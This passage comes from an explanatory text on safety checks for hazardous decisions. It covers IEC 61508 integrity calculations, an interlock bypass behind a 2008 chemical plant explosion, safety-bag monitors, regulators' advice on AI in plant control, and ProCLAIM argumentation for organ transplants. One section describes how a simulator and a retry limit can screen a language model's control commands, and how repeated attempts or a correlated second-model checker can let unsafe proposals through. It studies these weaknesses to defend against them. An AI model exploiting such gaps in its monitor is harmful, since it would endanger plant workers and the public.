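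Whether it does so depends on how often the plant tests it. Suppose that the sensor, computer and valve together have 2 dangerous undetected failures per million hours. A failure is about equally likely to occur at any time between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval before a test reveals it. If λ is the failure rate and T is the time between tests, the average probability that the function fails on demand is

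PFD ≈ λT / 2

A year has 8,760 hours, so a yearly test gives 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.88%. The vessel would then burst 8.8 times in a million years, which misses the target. Testing every six months halves the figure to 0.44% and meets it.

The company could also keep the yearly test and install a second shutdown valve in the same pipe, so that either one can stop the gas. Suppose that valves account for 1.4 of the 2 failures per million hours, and that one valve failure in ten affects both valves from a shared cause such as dirty gas. The function would then fail on about 0.33% of demands. Nearly all of these failures would come from the shared valve failures and from the sensor and computer, which still have no spare.

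### Integrity levels

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, in the late 1990s. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, describes how it slowly entered the mainstream over the following decade. Makers of sensors and safety computers use it, while companies that design and run process plants mostly work to a companion standard, IEC 61511. Both sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a function that the plant needs less than once a year, the bands are:

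| Level | Fails on demand | Reduces the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The shutdown function falls in the SIL 2 band with either test interval, but only half-yearly testing meets the 0.5% target. A company that ordered "a SIL 2 function" without specifying that target could get one nearly twice as likely to fail as it can accept.

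The calculation covers only equipment that wears out or breaks. If an engineer sets the limit to 19 bar instead of 14, the shutdown function will fail on every demand, even if the valve is new. The standards deal with such mistakes by requiring more rigorous specification, design and review at higher levels, as DO-178C does for aircraft software.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Multiplying the three numbers is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the plant saves money by using the control system's pressure sensor for the shutdown function too. If this sensor freezes at a low reading, the controller opens the control valve to raise the pressure, and the shutdown function doesn't act because it gets the same low reading. If all the dangerous events started this way, the vessel would burst once in a thousand years, 200 times more often than the company can accept.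 Under IEC 61511, the plant should therefore keep the two systems separate or show that sharing a part doesn't undermine the protection.

Duplicating a part helps less than it seems to if both copies have the same design fault. One remedy is to build the second from different components and software. Both standards and ABB, which makes safety systems, recommend this "diverse redundancy".

The company should not take any credit for the operator as a protection layer here, because the operator has only 40 seconds to respond and the alarm may come from the control system whose fault started the trouble. If the company assumed that the operator responds correctly to nine alarms in ten, the shutdown function could fail on 5% of demands and still meet the target, and SIL 1 equipment might be enough.

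Experience can also prove the estimates wrong. If the control valve sticks open three times in the first ten years, the company should probably assume 0.3 events a year instead of 0.1, and the shutdown function must then fail on no more than 0.17% of demands. IEC 61511 requires companies to compare what happens at the plant with their assumptions, which works only if somebody records every demand.

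### Tests, bypasses and changes

A proof test is designed to reveal failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. For the shutdown function, a technician might apply 14 bar to the sensor and check whether the valve closes completely. IEC 61511 requires the plant to have a written procedure for each test and a record of who did it, when, and what they found.

An incomplete test can cancel the benefit of frequent testing. Some plants move the valve only part of the way to avoid stopping production, which does not show whether it would shut tightly. If the half-yearly test finds nine in ten dangerous failures and the rest go unnoticed until an overhaul after ten years, the missed failures add 0.88 percentage points to the function's probability of failing on demand. The total is then about 1.3%, which is worse than with a complete test once a year.

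Technicians often have to bypass a safety function to test or repair it while the plant is running. The standard calls for controls on this, such as a key or password, a visible warning in the control room, and other protection for as long as the bypass lasts. These controls are needed because the function has little margin for bypasses. With half-yearly testing, it fails on 0.44% of demands, and the target is at most 0.5%, which leaves room for about five and a half hours of bypass a year. Two three-hour tests would exceed that, unless the plant protected the vessel in some other way during the tests, and so would one bypass that a technician forgot to remove at the end of a shift.

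Changes must go through a procedure known as management of change. If an engineer wants to raise the limit from 14 to 15 bar because the plant keeps stopping, somebody must first work out how this would affect the vessel, the time available and the calculation. An authorised person then approves or refuses the change. If it is approved, the plant updates its documents and tests. The procedure also covers temporary changes, which people are more likely to make informally.

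### An interlock that operators bypassed

The US Chemical Safety Board investigated an August 2008 explosion that killed two workers at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. The waste-treatment vessel that exploded used hot solvent to break down leftover methomyl, an insecticide. Operators had to fill the vessel with clean solvent and heat it before adding any waste, so that the methomyl would decompose gradually as it entered.

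An interlock was meant to keep the waste out until the vessel was hot enough. It was a blocking check on an operating decision, much like the Pennsylvania alert for warfarin, but the operators had bypassed it. Methomyl collected in solvent that was too cool to break it down steadily, then decomposed all at once, and the pressure burst the vessel.

According to the Board, the vessel's heater had a history of poor performance, which gave the operators a practical reason for the bypass. They were also restarting the unit after a long shutdown, using a new control system on which they had too little training. The Board criticised the safety review before the restart and found temporary changes that nobody had evaluated.

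"The heater is too weak" would have been a true but bad reason for an override, because the interlock existed to guard against a cold vessel. A checker that only stored reasons would have accepted it. In a proper review of the change, reviewers would have asked what happens to methomyl in a cool vessel, and the obvious solution was to repair the heater.

### A program that checks another program's commands

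A shutdown system acts only when the pressure is dangerous, but an automated monitor can check a command before it takes effect. IEC (2000), a catalogue of techniques that forms part of IEC 61508, describes a "safety bag", a monitor on an independent computer, written to a different specification from the main program. It must ensure that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". If the main computer is heading for a dangerous state, one of the two computers must return the system to a safe one. Like any other safety equipment, the safety bag needs the integrity level its task demands. Run-time assurance in aviation uses the same monitoring approach.

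It is important that the safety bag has a different specification from the main program, because two teams who write programs from the same document may both follow its mistakes. IEC gives this warning about a related technique, in which several versions of a program run side by side and compare their results. Engineers who write a safety bag start from the dangers and ask what the main program must never do.

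The standard's 2010 edition calls the technique a diverse monitor and also allows it on the same computer as the main program, if the developer can show that the two are independent. Risknowlogy's *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, from a company that sells courses on the standard, gives sample code for a pump that doses a chemical. A complicated controller calculates how fast the pump should run. The monitor then checks four things:

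- The message from the controller is complete and newer than the last one.
- The requested flow is at most 100 units.
- The flow has not risen by more than 10 units in a hundredth of a second.
- The measured flow is consistent with the request.

If every check passes, the monitor opens a gate that lets the controller set the pump for one cycle. Otherwise, the monitor switches the pump off. If the last approved flow was 60 units, the monitor would accept a command for 68 a hundredth of a second later but reject one for 75, because that rise is too fast even though 75 is below the limit.

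Risknowlogy advises developers to keep a monitor simple and to give it control of the output, since a monitor that the main program can ignore gives no protection. The last check in this short example has a fault. It fails whenever the controller requests flow and the measured flow is zero. The measured flow is always zero when the pump is stopped, so the monitor as written would never let the pump start. As with hospital alerts, a test that used only dangerous commands would miss this fault.

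The example also uses "off" as the safe state. That is reasonable for a chemical that is harmful in excess, but if the pump adds disinfectant to drinking water, stopping it could make people ill. The code has no check for a flow that is too low.

### The safety bag in a railway

Elektra, an Austrian railway interlocking, used an early safety bag. An interlocking sets points and signals so that trains cannot receive conflicting routes. *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) describes the prototype. Its safety module held about 100 to 200 safety conditions as "production rules", each of which links a condition to a response. The developers wrote the rules in OPS83, a language for artificial intelligence, which in the 1980s often meant programs that reasoned with explicit rules.

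Suppose a signaller asks for a route through a junction. The main program works out which points to move and proposes turning the signal green. A rule in the safety bag might forbid a green signal while any points on the route are unlocked. If one set has not locked, the safety bag blocks the proposal and the signal stays red. An investigator could find the rule and the state of the points without needing to understand how the main program chose the route.

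*The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) reports that Alcatel Austria began developing the system in 1985 and put the first one into operation in 1989. By 1995 about 15 were running. Each system had two channels of different design to guard against design faults, and three copies of its equipment so that it could keep working when one broke down.

This shows that railways could use a rule-based checker every day, but it is weak evidence about rare failures. Fifteen systems over six years amount to at most 90 years of operation, or about 800,000 hours. Even if none had failed dangerously, the true rate of dangerous failures could be almost 4 per million hours. For equipment in constant use, the strictest level of IEC 61508 requires less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

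Elektra also had a fallback that many checkers lack, since a red signal is nearly always safe. IEC notes that when a system has a safe state, its designers can require all the programs to agree and stop the system if they don't. Without a safe state, as with many prescriptions, designers may have to use a majority vote or a middle value.

Nor can a safety bag consider a reason for an exception. If a rule is wrong for today's conditions, somebody has to change the rule or bypass it. (Researchers have also tried ProCLAIM, the model for deliberating over actions, on industrial wastewater, where such exceptions arise.)

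The IEC catalogue also lists the use of artificial intelligence to predict and correct faults while the plant is running, but IEC refers readers to a recommendation against it. This is compatible with its position on safety bags, because a mistaken veto from a safety bag usually stops a train, whereas a mistaken repair could put the system into a state that nobody has analysed.

### What governments advise about language models

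In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries set out a joint position in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from the American cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and that language models can invent plausible falsehoods. They conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary.

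The warning doesn't apply to everything the agencies call AI. Their broad definition covers some conventional safety instrumented systems, which follow rules that people wrote, and they don't object to those. They say machine-learning models are already common near the equipment, for example to spot early signs of a fault. Language models are typically used further from the equipment, in business systems, sometimes on data copied from the plant.

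CISA and its partners also list false information given to decision-makers as a cause of unsafe conditions, so the warning is also relevant to a language model that only advises an operator, even though a person makes the decision. An operator with 40 seconds to decide cannot check a paragraph of advice. Advice on next week's maintenance is easier to defend, because an engineer has time to compare it with other evidence.

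For AI that influences the equipment directly, the agencies recommend:

- people who can step in before a problem grows
- limits beyond which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control
- tests away from the running plant first
- a log of the system's inputs and outputs, with times

They also want the AI to have its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and other machines. An investigator could then tell whether the operator or the software opened a valve, which is impossible if the software works under the operator's name.

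The agencies encourage operators to ask for a clear account of how the AI reached its output, but call it "an open question" whether current techniques for explaining AI are adequate for industrial plants. They also point out that developers usually build randomness into language models. An investigator who gives the model the same inputs a year later may therefore get a different answer.

### International standards for AI in safety functions

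Neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 61511 covers how to assess a neural network. ISO and IEC began to address this with a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), which describes risks and methods. They have since been preparing a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to the British standards body BSI, the specification will apply to all types of AI unless it states otherwise, and will include details specific to machine learning. In May 2026, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* still listed the German standards body's version of the requirements as a project.

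The specification covers three uses of AI, which would look like this on the invented vessel:

| Use | Example |
|---|---|
| AI inside a safety function | A neural network decides when to close the shutdown valve |
| A conventional safety function that guards an AI system | AI controls the pressure, and the ordinary shutdown at 14 bar stays in place |
| AI that helps to design a safety function | A language model drafts the list of shutdown limits for engineers to check |

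Keeping the ordinary shutdown in place is the easiest of these to defend, because the company can still calculate how often the sensor and valve will fail. But it does not know how often the AI will cause a dangerous rise in pressure. If that happened once a year instead of once in ten years, the shutdown function could be allowed to fail on at most 0.05% of demands. The company would then need a SIL 3 function where SIL 2 had been enough, and it might not discover this until the AI had been running for years.

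### The nuclear regulators' position

In September 2024, nuclear regulators in Canada, Britain and the United States published joint principles on AI, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). The British regulator's announcement, *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (ONR, 2024), calls this the first such collaboration between international regulators. The principles are neither requirements nor formal guidance, and approval in one country does not bind the others.

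The regulators sort uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the AI acts. If engineers use AI to help design a safety system, a mistake could be serious, but they have time to verify the result. If AI directly helps control or protect a reactor, people may not be able to check its output in time, so either the AI must work properly or something more robust must contain its failures.

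They recommend using the simplest suitable technology, and often adding a simple system alongside the AI to stop unknown failures from causing harm. Safety should never depend on a single layer. Where the consequences of failure are severe enough, they expect AI to be "very challenging to justify", although they accept that better verification methods could change this in future. They are more open to AI that takes over hazardous work inside a sealed glove box, if the lower radiation dose to workers clearly outweighs the risk of damage to the box.

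In one of their examples, an AI with no safety task studies maintenance records for a power station's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more unexpected stops, each of which can force the reactor to shut down and so place extra demands on its protection system. Similarly, if AI cut the maintenance of the invented vessel's control valve and the valve stuck open twice as often, the vessel would burst 8.8 times in a million years, even with half-yearly tests and a perfectly sound shutdown function. A company that assessed only the AI in its safety systems would miss this risk.

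### Trying out a language model's commands in a simulator

A plant that used a language model to propose control actions could test each proposal in a simulator first. Suppose the model suggests raising the vessel's pressure to 11.5 bar to compensate for a weak pump. The simulator predicts that the pressure would briefly reach 12.8 bar, above the alarm limit, so a simple rule rejects the proposal and returns the prediction to the model. The model then suggests 10.8 bar. The simulator predicts a peak of 11.4 bar, which is below the limit, so the plant carries out the command.

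This arrangement resembles a safety bag, but a simulator is much harder to verify than a list of limits. The simulator may be set up with a control valve that closes in 5 seconds when the real one has become sticky and takes 20. The pressure would then rise higher than predicted, and the plant would depend on the shutdown at 14 bar. The shutdown function must therefore not rely on anything the simulator calculates.

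Letting the model try again after a rejection also raises the chance that an unsafe proposal gets through. If the simulator wrongly passes 2% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of ten unsafe proposals is about 18% (1 − 0.98^10). The plant should limit the number of attempts and then hand the problem to an operator. It should also store the rejected proposals, so that an auditor can tell how many attempts came before the accepted one.

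A second language model could replace the simulator as the checker, and could use information that no simulator represents, such as a note from the previous shift. But it may have learned the same mistakes as the first model from similar training data, and nobody could quantify how often both would be wrong together. The company therefore could not count it as an independent layer in the calculation for the vessel, even if its objections were sensible.

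## How an argument-based checker reaches a verdict

Unlike a safety bag, an argument-based checker can evaluate a reason for an exception. Doctors, engineers or other software give it reasons for and against a proposed action, and it works out which reasons survive the objections to them. Researchers in Spain and Britain developed ProCLAIM, a model of such a checker, mainly for organ transplants.

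### A disputed lung

Donated organs are scarce, and hospitals discard some that could have saved a patient. In *Agents Deliberating Over Action Proposals Using the ProCLAIM Model*, Tolchinsky, Atkinson and colleagues explain that doctors at the donor's hospital decided alone whether to offer an organ. Under the guidelines, a history of smoking was reason enough to reject a lung. Some qualified doctors would still have used the lung if the donor had no chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways that smoking often causes. But a surgeon at the recipient's hospital had no chance to make that case. With ProCLAIM, doctors at both hospitals would debate whether the lung was usable before anyone discarded it.

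Suppose a donor smoked but had no COPD. He also had endocarditis, a bacterial infection of the heart's inner lining, which could spread to the recipient. Penicillin would prevent this, but the recipient may be allergic to it. (This example combines the smoking and the infection, which Tolchinsky and colleagues treat separately.) The doctors could put forward six arguments.

| Name | Argument | Attacks |
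|---|---|---|
| Transplant | A lung is available for this patient, so transplant it | Nothing |
| Smoking | The donor smoked, so the graft will fail | Transplant, No disease |
| No disease | The donor had no COPD, so his smoking will not make the graft fail | Smoking |
| Infection | The donor had endocarditis, so the recipient will get a severe infection | Transplant, Penicillin |
| Penicillin | Penicillin will prevent the infection | Infection |
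| Allergy | The recipient is allergic to penicillin and will have a dangerous reaction | Penicillin |

Smoking and No disease attack each other because the doctors disagree about whether smoking matters in this donor. Smoking attacks Transplant only one way, because whoever proposes the transplant merely assumes that there is no reason against it, and Smoking contradicts that assumption. Similarly, Allergy attacks Penicillin one way because anyone who suggests penicillin assumes that the patient can take it.

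### Attack, defence and the grounded extension

The six arguments and their attacks form an argumentation framework. Dung defined this in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995) as a set of arguments with a relation specifying which argument attacks which. He deliberately ignored the content of the arguments, so the same calculation works for arguments about a lung, a prescription or a pressure limit. The calculation therefore cannot detect a false argument, and someone has to keep false arguments out or attack them.

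A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks every one of that argument's attackers. For any set S, F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends:

F(S) = {A : for every B that attacks A, some C in S attacks B}

The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. In other words, it defends all its own members and nothing else. Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, gives a procedure for finding it that a person could follow on paper:

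1. Accept every argument that has no attackers, or only rejected ones.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Repeat both steps until nothing changes, then mark the remaining arguments undecided.

An accepted argument is called justified, and a rejected one is called defeated. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else affects them, both stay undecided, because neither can be accepted until the other is rejected.

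A further argument can break such a tie. In Dung's example, two people from countries at war discuss who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the second's government for not recognising his own, and the second makes the same complaint in return. The first then adds that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would excuse his own for not recognising it. No argument attacks this one, so the procedure accepts it even if it is untrue, and therefore rejects the second person's reply and accepts the original complaint.

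### The verdict on the lung

ProCLAIM can also settle a mutual attack by rating one argument stronger, which cancels the weaker argument's attack. For example, it might rate No disease stronger than Smoking, and Penicillin stronger than Infection.

If the recipient has no allergy, nobody submits Allergy. The checker accepts No disease and Penicillin, because they have no effective attackers, and rejects Smoking and Infection. In the next round, the checker accepts Transplant because both of its attackers have been rejected.

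If the recipient is allergic, the checker starts by accepting No disease and Allergy and rejecting Smoking and Penicillin. This removes Infection's only attacker, so in the next round the checker accepts Infection and rejects Transplant. No disease can't prevent this because it answers a different objection. The preference for Penicillin over Infection doesn't help either, because preferences in this example settle only mutual attacks, so Allergy defeats Penicillin however much a doctor favours the drug.

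Now suppose neither smoking argument is preferred over the other. Both stay undecided, and if the recipient is not allergic, so does Transplant. If the recipient is allergic, Infection defeats Transplant however the smoking dispute is resolved.

| Preferred smoking argument | Recipient not allergic | Recipient allergic |
|---|---|---|
| No disease | Justified | Defeated |
| Neither | Undecided | Defeated |
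| Smoking | Defeated | Defeated |

For a recipient without the allergy, the same medical facts can lead to any of the three verdicts, depending on the preference. An investigator who had all the arguments but not the preferences could not reconstruct the decision.

A verdict also applies only to the arguments submitted so far. If a doctor suggests a different antibiotic for the allergic recipient, nobody objects, and the checker ranks this argument above Infection, then Infection is defeated again. The transplant is then justified as long as the checker also ranks No disease above Smoking.

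Caminada also describes a kind of debate that settles the status of one argument without labelling the whole framework. A proponent puts forward the argument, then an opponent and the proponent take turns attacking each other's last argument. Only the opponent may repeat an argument. The argument is in the grounded extension if the proponent can win whatever the opponent does.

In the tied smoking dispute, the opponent attacks Transplant with Smoking, and the proponent replies with No disease. The opponent repeats Smoking, and the proponent loses because they have no new reply. The verdict is undecided because a proponent of Smoking would lose in the same way, so the first loss does not prove that the donor's smoking is a good reason to discard the lung. A record of such a debate could show a doctor the step at which the proponent of the transplant had no new reply.

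### Why a safety check should use a cautious test

Dung also defined less cautious tests. A preferred extension is a set of arguments that do not attack one another and together attack all their attackers. It must also not be part of any larger set that meets these conditions. The tied smoking dispute, with no allergy, has two preferred extensions. One contains Smoking and Penicillin, and the other contains No disease, Penicillin and Transplant. A checker could accept every argument that appears in at least one preferred extension, or only those that appear in all of them.

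These tests also differ in a less obvious case. Suppose a doctor's only objection to using a donor's lung is that the donor had an unexplained fever. One colleague attributes the fever to a treatable urinary infection, and another to a harmless drug reaction. The two explanations attack each other, but both also attack the objection.

| Test | Accepts the transplant in the tied smoking dispute? | Accepts it in the fever dispute? |
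|---|---|---|
| Grounded extension | No | No |
| In every preferred extension | No | Yes |
| In at least one preferred extension | Yes | Yes |

The boldest test would pass the smoker's lung because one of two evenly matched opinions favours it, which is a poor basis for a safety decision. The middle test would pass the fever because it has an innocent explanation whichever colleague is right. That seems a better reason, but both colleagues could be wrong, and their disagreement suggests that nobody knows what caused the fever. The grounded test leaves the question open, so a person has to look at it.

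Dung's stable extensions are even less suitable. A stable extension must attack every argument outside it, and some frameworks have no stable extension. In Caminada's example, Bert calls Ernie unreliable, Ernie calls Elmo unreliable and Elmo calls Bert unreliable. No set of these arguments is stable, so a checker using this test could not return a verdict. The grounded test marks all three arguments as undecided.

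A patient may die waiting for a lung while the verdict is undecided, so a hospital would have to agree beforehand who resolves undecided cases and how quickly. If it treated them all as refusals, it would go back to discarding smokers' lungs whenever the doctors disagreed.

### What the calculation costs

The grounded test takes little computation. *Computing Grounded Extensions Of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Nofal, Atkinson and Dunne, 2021) presents an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks. The lung example has six arguments and seven attacks. Twenty separate disputes like the tied one about smoking would contain 40 arguments and 40 attacks, which is still trivial for a computer.

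The same 20 disputes produce 2^20, or more than a million, preferred extensions, because each can be resolved in two ways. A good program need not list them all, but *Towards Fixed-Parameter Tractable Algorithms for Argumentation*, by Dvořák, Pichler and Woltran, describes most computational problems in this field as intractable, which means that no known method stays fast on every large framework.

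Speed is only a weak reason to choose the grounded test for ProCLAIM, and caution is a better one. Each ProCLAIM argument replies to one earlier argument, so the framework forms a tree. Dvořák and colleagues cite a result that many of the hard problems take only linear time on frameworks close enough to trees, although turning that result into an efficient program takes further work.

A checker that builds its own arguments from rules needs extra computation, because a modest number of rules can combine into a very large number of arguments. In *Computing the justification status of literals in polynomial time*, Odekerken, Bex and colleagues address this problem for a widely used way of building arguments. Polynomial time means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. In ProCLAIM, though, doctors have to think of the arguments and type them in,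 which is likely to be the slow part.

### Schemes and critical questions

ProCLAIM uses argument schemes to help doctors think of the right arguments. A scheme is a reusable pattern of reasoning with a set of critical questions, which are the standard ways to challenge an argument of that pattern. Tolchinsky and colleagues start from a general scheme for arguing that an action should be taken in given circumstances because it will bring about a state that achieves a goal and promotes a value. They leave out the value because they assume that everyone involved wants the best quality of life for the recipient, so they don't consider the cost of the operation, for example.

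Every ProCLAIM argument has five parts:

⟨context, new facts, proposed action, effect, harm⟩

In Smoking, the context is that there is a lung and a possible recipient. The new fact is that the donor smoked, the proposed action is the transplant, the effect is that the recipient rejects the lung, and the harm is graft failure. In an argument for the transplant, the harm is "nil", because the argument is that no harm will result.

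When somebody submits an argument like Smoking or Infection, ProCLAIM offers three critical questions in reply:

- Will the stated effect really happen? No disease answers that it will not, because the donor had no COPD.
- Would the effect do this recipient the stated harm? If the donor had HIV, a surgeon could answer that the recipient already has it.
- Could a further action prevent the effect? Penicillin answers that it could.

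Each of these answers adds a new fact or treatment, so the next step is to check whether that addition causes harm of its own. For instance, the recipient may be allergic to the treatment. In the HIV example, a doctor could object that a recipient who already has the virus may get a superinfection from the donor's strain. Whether an organ is usable therefore depends on who receives it and how doctors treat that person.

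Tolchinsky and colleagues also planned a type of reply that makes a fact more specific. For example, cancer in the donor normally rules out a transplant because the recipient could develop it, but a doctor could reply that this donor's cancer was not systemic.

The questions work like a checklist. They remind a surgeon who has thought only about COPD to consider preventive treatment, and one who suggests penicillin to consider its side effects. *Deliberation dialogues for reasoning about safety critical actions* notes that the schemes also keep the discussion tightly focused. But like any checklist, the questions help only with the kinds of problem their writers thought of.

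### What happens when an argument departs from the guideline

A program called the mediator agent runs the discussion. It lists the replies open to participants, admits or rejects each argument they submit, and evaluates the admitted arguments with Dung's method. It uses four sources of information for these tasks. The No disease argument, which contradicts the guideline on smokers' lungs, shows how these sources work together.

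The repository of argument schemes contains the patterns and critical questions. When the donor's doctor submits the argument Smoking, the mediator uses the repository to tell the surgeon at the other hospital that she may question whether the graft will fail. She fills in the scheme with the fact that the donor had no COPD. The repository allows her objection but has no information about whether it is medically sound.

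The mediator next compares her argument with the guideline knowledge, a coded version of the agreed criteria for accepting organs. Smoking matches these criteria, but No disease does not. The comparison is meant to filter out spurious arguments, such as a claim that the lung is fine because the donor enjoyed swimming. If the mediator used only this comparison, it would also reject No disease, and the surgeon would be no better off than with an ordinary rule-based checker.

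An argument that departs from the guideline can still be accepted if past cases support it. The case base stores past transplants and the arguments doctors gave at the time. If earlier recipients did well with lungs from smokers without COPD, the mediator can admit the argument No disease and rank it above Smoking. The mediator can also add arguments from similar cases that nobody has raised in this one.

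Finally, the argument source manager tracks who makes each argument. If the surgeon's unit has a good record with organs it claimed were usable, the mediator can treat her argument as stronger. Arguments whose strength falls below a set threshold are left out of the calculation.

ProCLAIM's developers intended the case base to correct the guideline as well. The guideline knowledge should change to allow departures that succeed often enough and to forbid compliant decisions that keep failing. This is an attractive way to fix outdated guidelines, but the evidence would be lopsided. Nobody learns how a discarded lung would have performed, so the case base can correct a rule that is too lax far more easily than one that is too strict. There would also be few cases. Even 20 successful transplants in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 14%, since at that rate there is still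 a 5% chance that all 20 succeed.

Each new case can also change the strength of an argument, so two identical lungs might get different verdicts a month apart. To explain either verdict, an investigator would need the case base as it stood on the day of that verdict.

### Finding the fact that matters

Doctors often have to decide before they know everything. If nobody knows whether the recipient is allergic to penicillin, the checker can run its calculation twice, once with Allergy as a hypothetical argument and once without. If it prefers No disease to Smoking, the transplant is defeated with Allergy and justified without it, so somebody should find out about the allergy before the operation.

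A test matters only if its result could change the verdict. Suppose instead that the recipient is known to be allergic and no other antibiotic is suitable, but the doctors are unsure whether the donor had COPD. Infection defeats Transplant whether or not the donor had COPD, so examining his lungs further would not change the verdict.

If both facts are unknown, the transplant is justified only if the recipient has no allergy and the donor had no COPD. One bad result is enough to stop it, so the doctors should start with whichever test is quicker or more likely to reveal a problem.

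The checker has to try every combination of the unknown facts, because some facts change the verdict only in combination. If either of two antibiotics could prevent the infection, an allergy to just one leaves the verdict unchanged, but an allergy to both would rule out the transplant. Each unknown fact doubles the number of runs. Ten unknown facts need 1,024 runs, which is easy, but 30 need more than a billion.

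No such test would help in the tied smoking dispute, because the doctors agree that the donor smoked and had no COPD but disagree about what follows from those facts. Someone with the authority to decide has to make a judgement. Hypothetical arguments also cannot reveal a danger that no scheme or past case covers.

### The presumption of safety

ProCLAIM treats a proposed action as appropriate unless someone successfully argues otherwise. Once some minimum conditions are met, such as an available organ and a possible recipient, the argument Transplant needs no further support. If nobody submits another argument, Transplant has no attackers, and the procedure accepts it in the first round. A lung that nobody examined properly therefore gets the same verdict as one whose doctors raised and answered every objection.

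The grounded test withholds approval while an objection remains unresolved, but it cannot account for objections that nobody has raised, which is a serious weakness in a safety check. If the donor's endocarditis is missing from his file, the checker approves the lung.

Tolchinsky and colleagues have a reasonable motive for the presumption, since they want to stop hospitals from discarding good organs. The opposite presumption would be unworkable if it required doctors to rule out every conceivable danger. But a hospital could reverse the burden of proof for a few critical facts. For example, the checker could start every discussion with the argument "Nobody has confirmed the donor's infection tests", which would attack Transplant and defeat it until someone entered the results. The list of such arguments would have to be short, because each one could block the transplant of a good lung over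 a missing form.

### Disputed facts and clashing remedies

The doctors in the example accept the facts but disagree about what they mean. ProCLAIM depends on that acceptance. Its schemes let a surgeon argue that smoking did no damage, but not that the donor never smoked. Tolchinsky and colleagues left arguments that dispute the facts for future work.

The definitions favour whoever states a fact first, because a new fact must be consistent with the facts already in that line of argument. Suppose the recipient's file lists a penicillin allergy, but the surgeon believes the entry records a harmless childhood rash. Once another doctor has submitted Allergy, a reply that the recipient is not allergic contradicts the context, and the mediator should refuse it. Somebody has to correct the file outside the discussion. If the audit record covers only the discussion, it will omit this correction,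 even though the correction decided the case.

A different problem arises when two lines of argument end in treatments that conflict. Transplant recipients take drugs that weaken their immune system, so a doctor might object that this recipient could get Pneumocystis pneumonia. A colleague responds by proposing TMP/Sulfa. In another line, a doctor objects that the recipient is prone to blood clots, and a colleague proposes warfarin. Both objections are defeated, so the transplant is justified. But the patient would receive both drugs, the combination that the Pennsylvania alert was designed to prevent.

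A doctor who noticed the clash between treatments could raise it as a new objection. The critical questions make this less likely, because they address each treatment within its own line of argument. The obvious remedy is to submit all the accepted treatments together at the end, as a single plan, for a second round. Six treatments make 15 pairs, which an ordinary interaction checker could check instantly.

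### Likelihood and harm

One argument in ProCLAIM is that the recipient will get a severe infection. This argument has no probability attached, so a 1% risk and a 60% risk produce the same attack. ACAS X, by contrast, weighs the chance of a collision against the drawbacks of an unnecessary alert.

Patients could die because of this difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an allergic recipient would have a 5% chance of dying from the donor's infection, but a 40% chance of dying before another lung became available. Most people would choose the transplant, but the Infection argument defeats the argument for it. The surgeon can't submit the argument that the patient may die without the lung, because in these schemes an argument for an action has to show that the action does no harm, and there is no place for the harm of doing nothing. ProCLAIM could therefore keep patients from treatment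 they need, as the Pennsylvania alert did.

Researchers have added probabilities to argumentation frameworks. If there is a 5% chance that the recipient is allergic, and everything else is as in the first example, the transplant is justified with a probability of 95%. In general, the calculation has to cover every combination of arguments and attacks that may hold, so the time it takes grows exponentially. In *Computing Grounded Semantics of Uncontroversial Acyclic Constellation Probabilistic Argumentation in Linear Time*, Bistarelli, David and colleagues present a much faster method for a restricted class of frameworks, in which no chain of attacks loops back to its start. Two arguments that attack each other form such a loop, so ProCLAIM would have to settle every mutual attack before using this method.

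Even then, the 95% would be only the probability that the argument for the transplant holds up. It doesn't measure how bad the outcome would be if the argument failed, or what would happen to the patient if the surgeon declined the lung. To weigh those outcomes, a hospital would need a separate calculation, and it could use the arguments to decide which outcomes to include.

### Who is arguing

The source manager can decide a case by itself. When the recipient has no allergy, the transplant is justified if the checker ranks No disease above Smoking and defeated if it ranks Smoking higher. If the case base contains nothing relevant, the verdict could depend only on the reputations of the two hospitals.

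Weighing arguments by the reputation of the people who make them has some merit. A surgeon whose unit has successfully transplanted many smokers' lungs probably knows more about them than a doctor who has always followed the guideline. But her unit's record may be good because it accepts healthier patients, and a new unit with equally good surgeons has no record at all. Reputation is also irrelevant to many arguments. A junior nurse who reports that the recipient once collapsed after taking penicillin may be right, but the checker will leave her report out of its calculation if her standing puts it below the threshold.

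A safer design would ignore reputation when someone reports a fact about the patient, and use it only when experts disagree about what the facts mean. The checker could also run each case with and without the reputation scores. If the verdict changed, the hospital would know that it depended on reputation, and could ask another specialist before anyone accepted or discarded the lung.

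## Argument-based systems that have been built and tested

ProCLAIM's verdicts follow from its definitions, but finding out whether such a checker improves decisions requires a trial. Researchers have built several argument-based systems for medicine and tested a few with doctors.

| System | Decision it supports | Strongest evidence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | Treatment of breast cancer patients at hospital meetings | Field study | Advice against guidelines |
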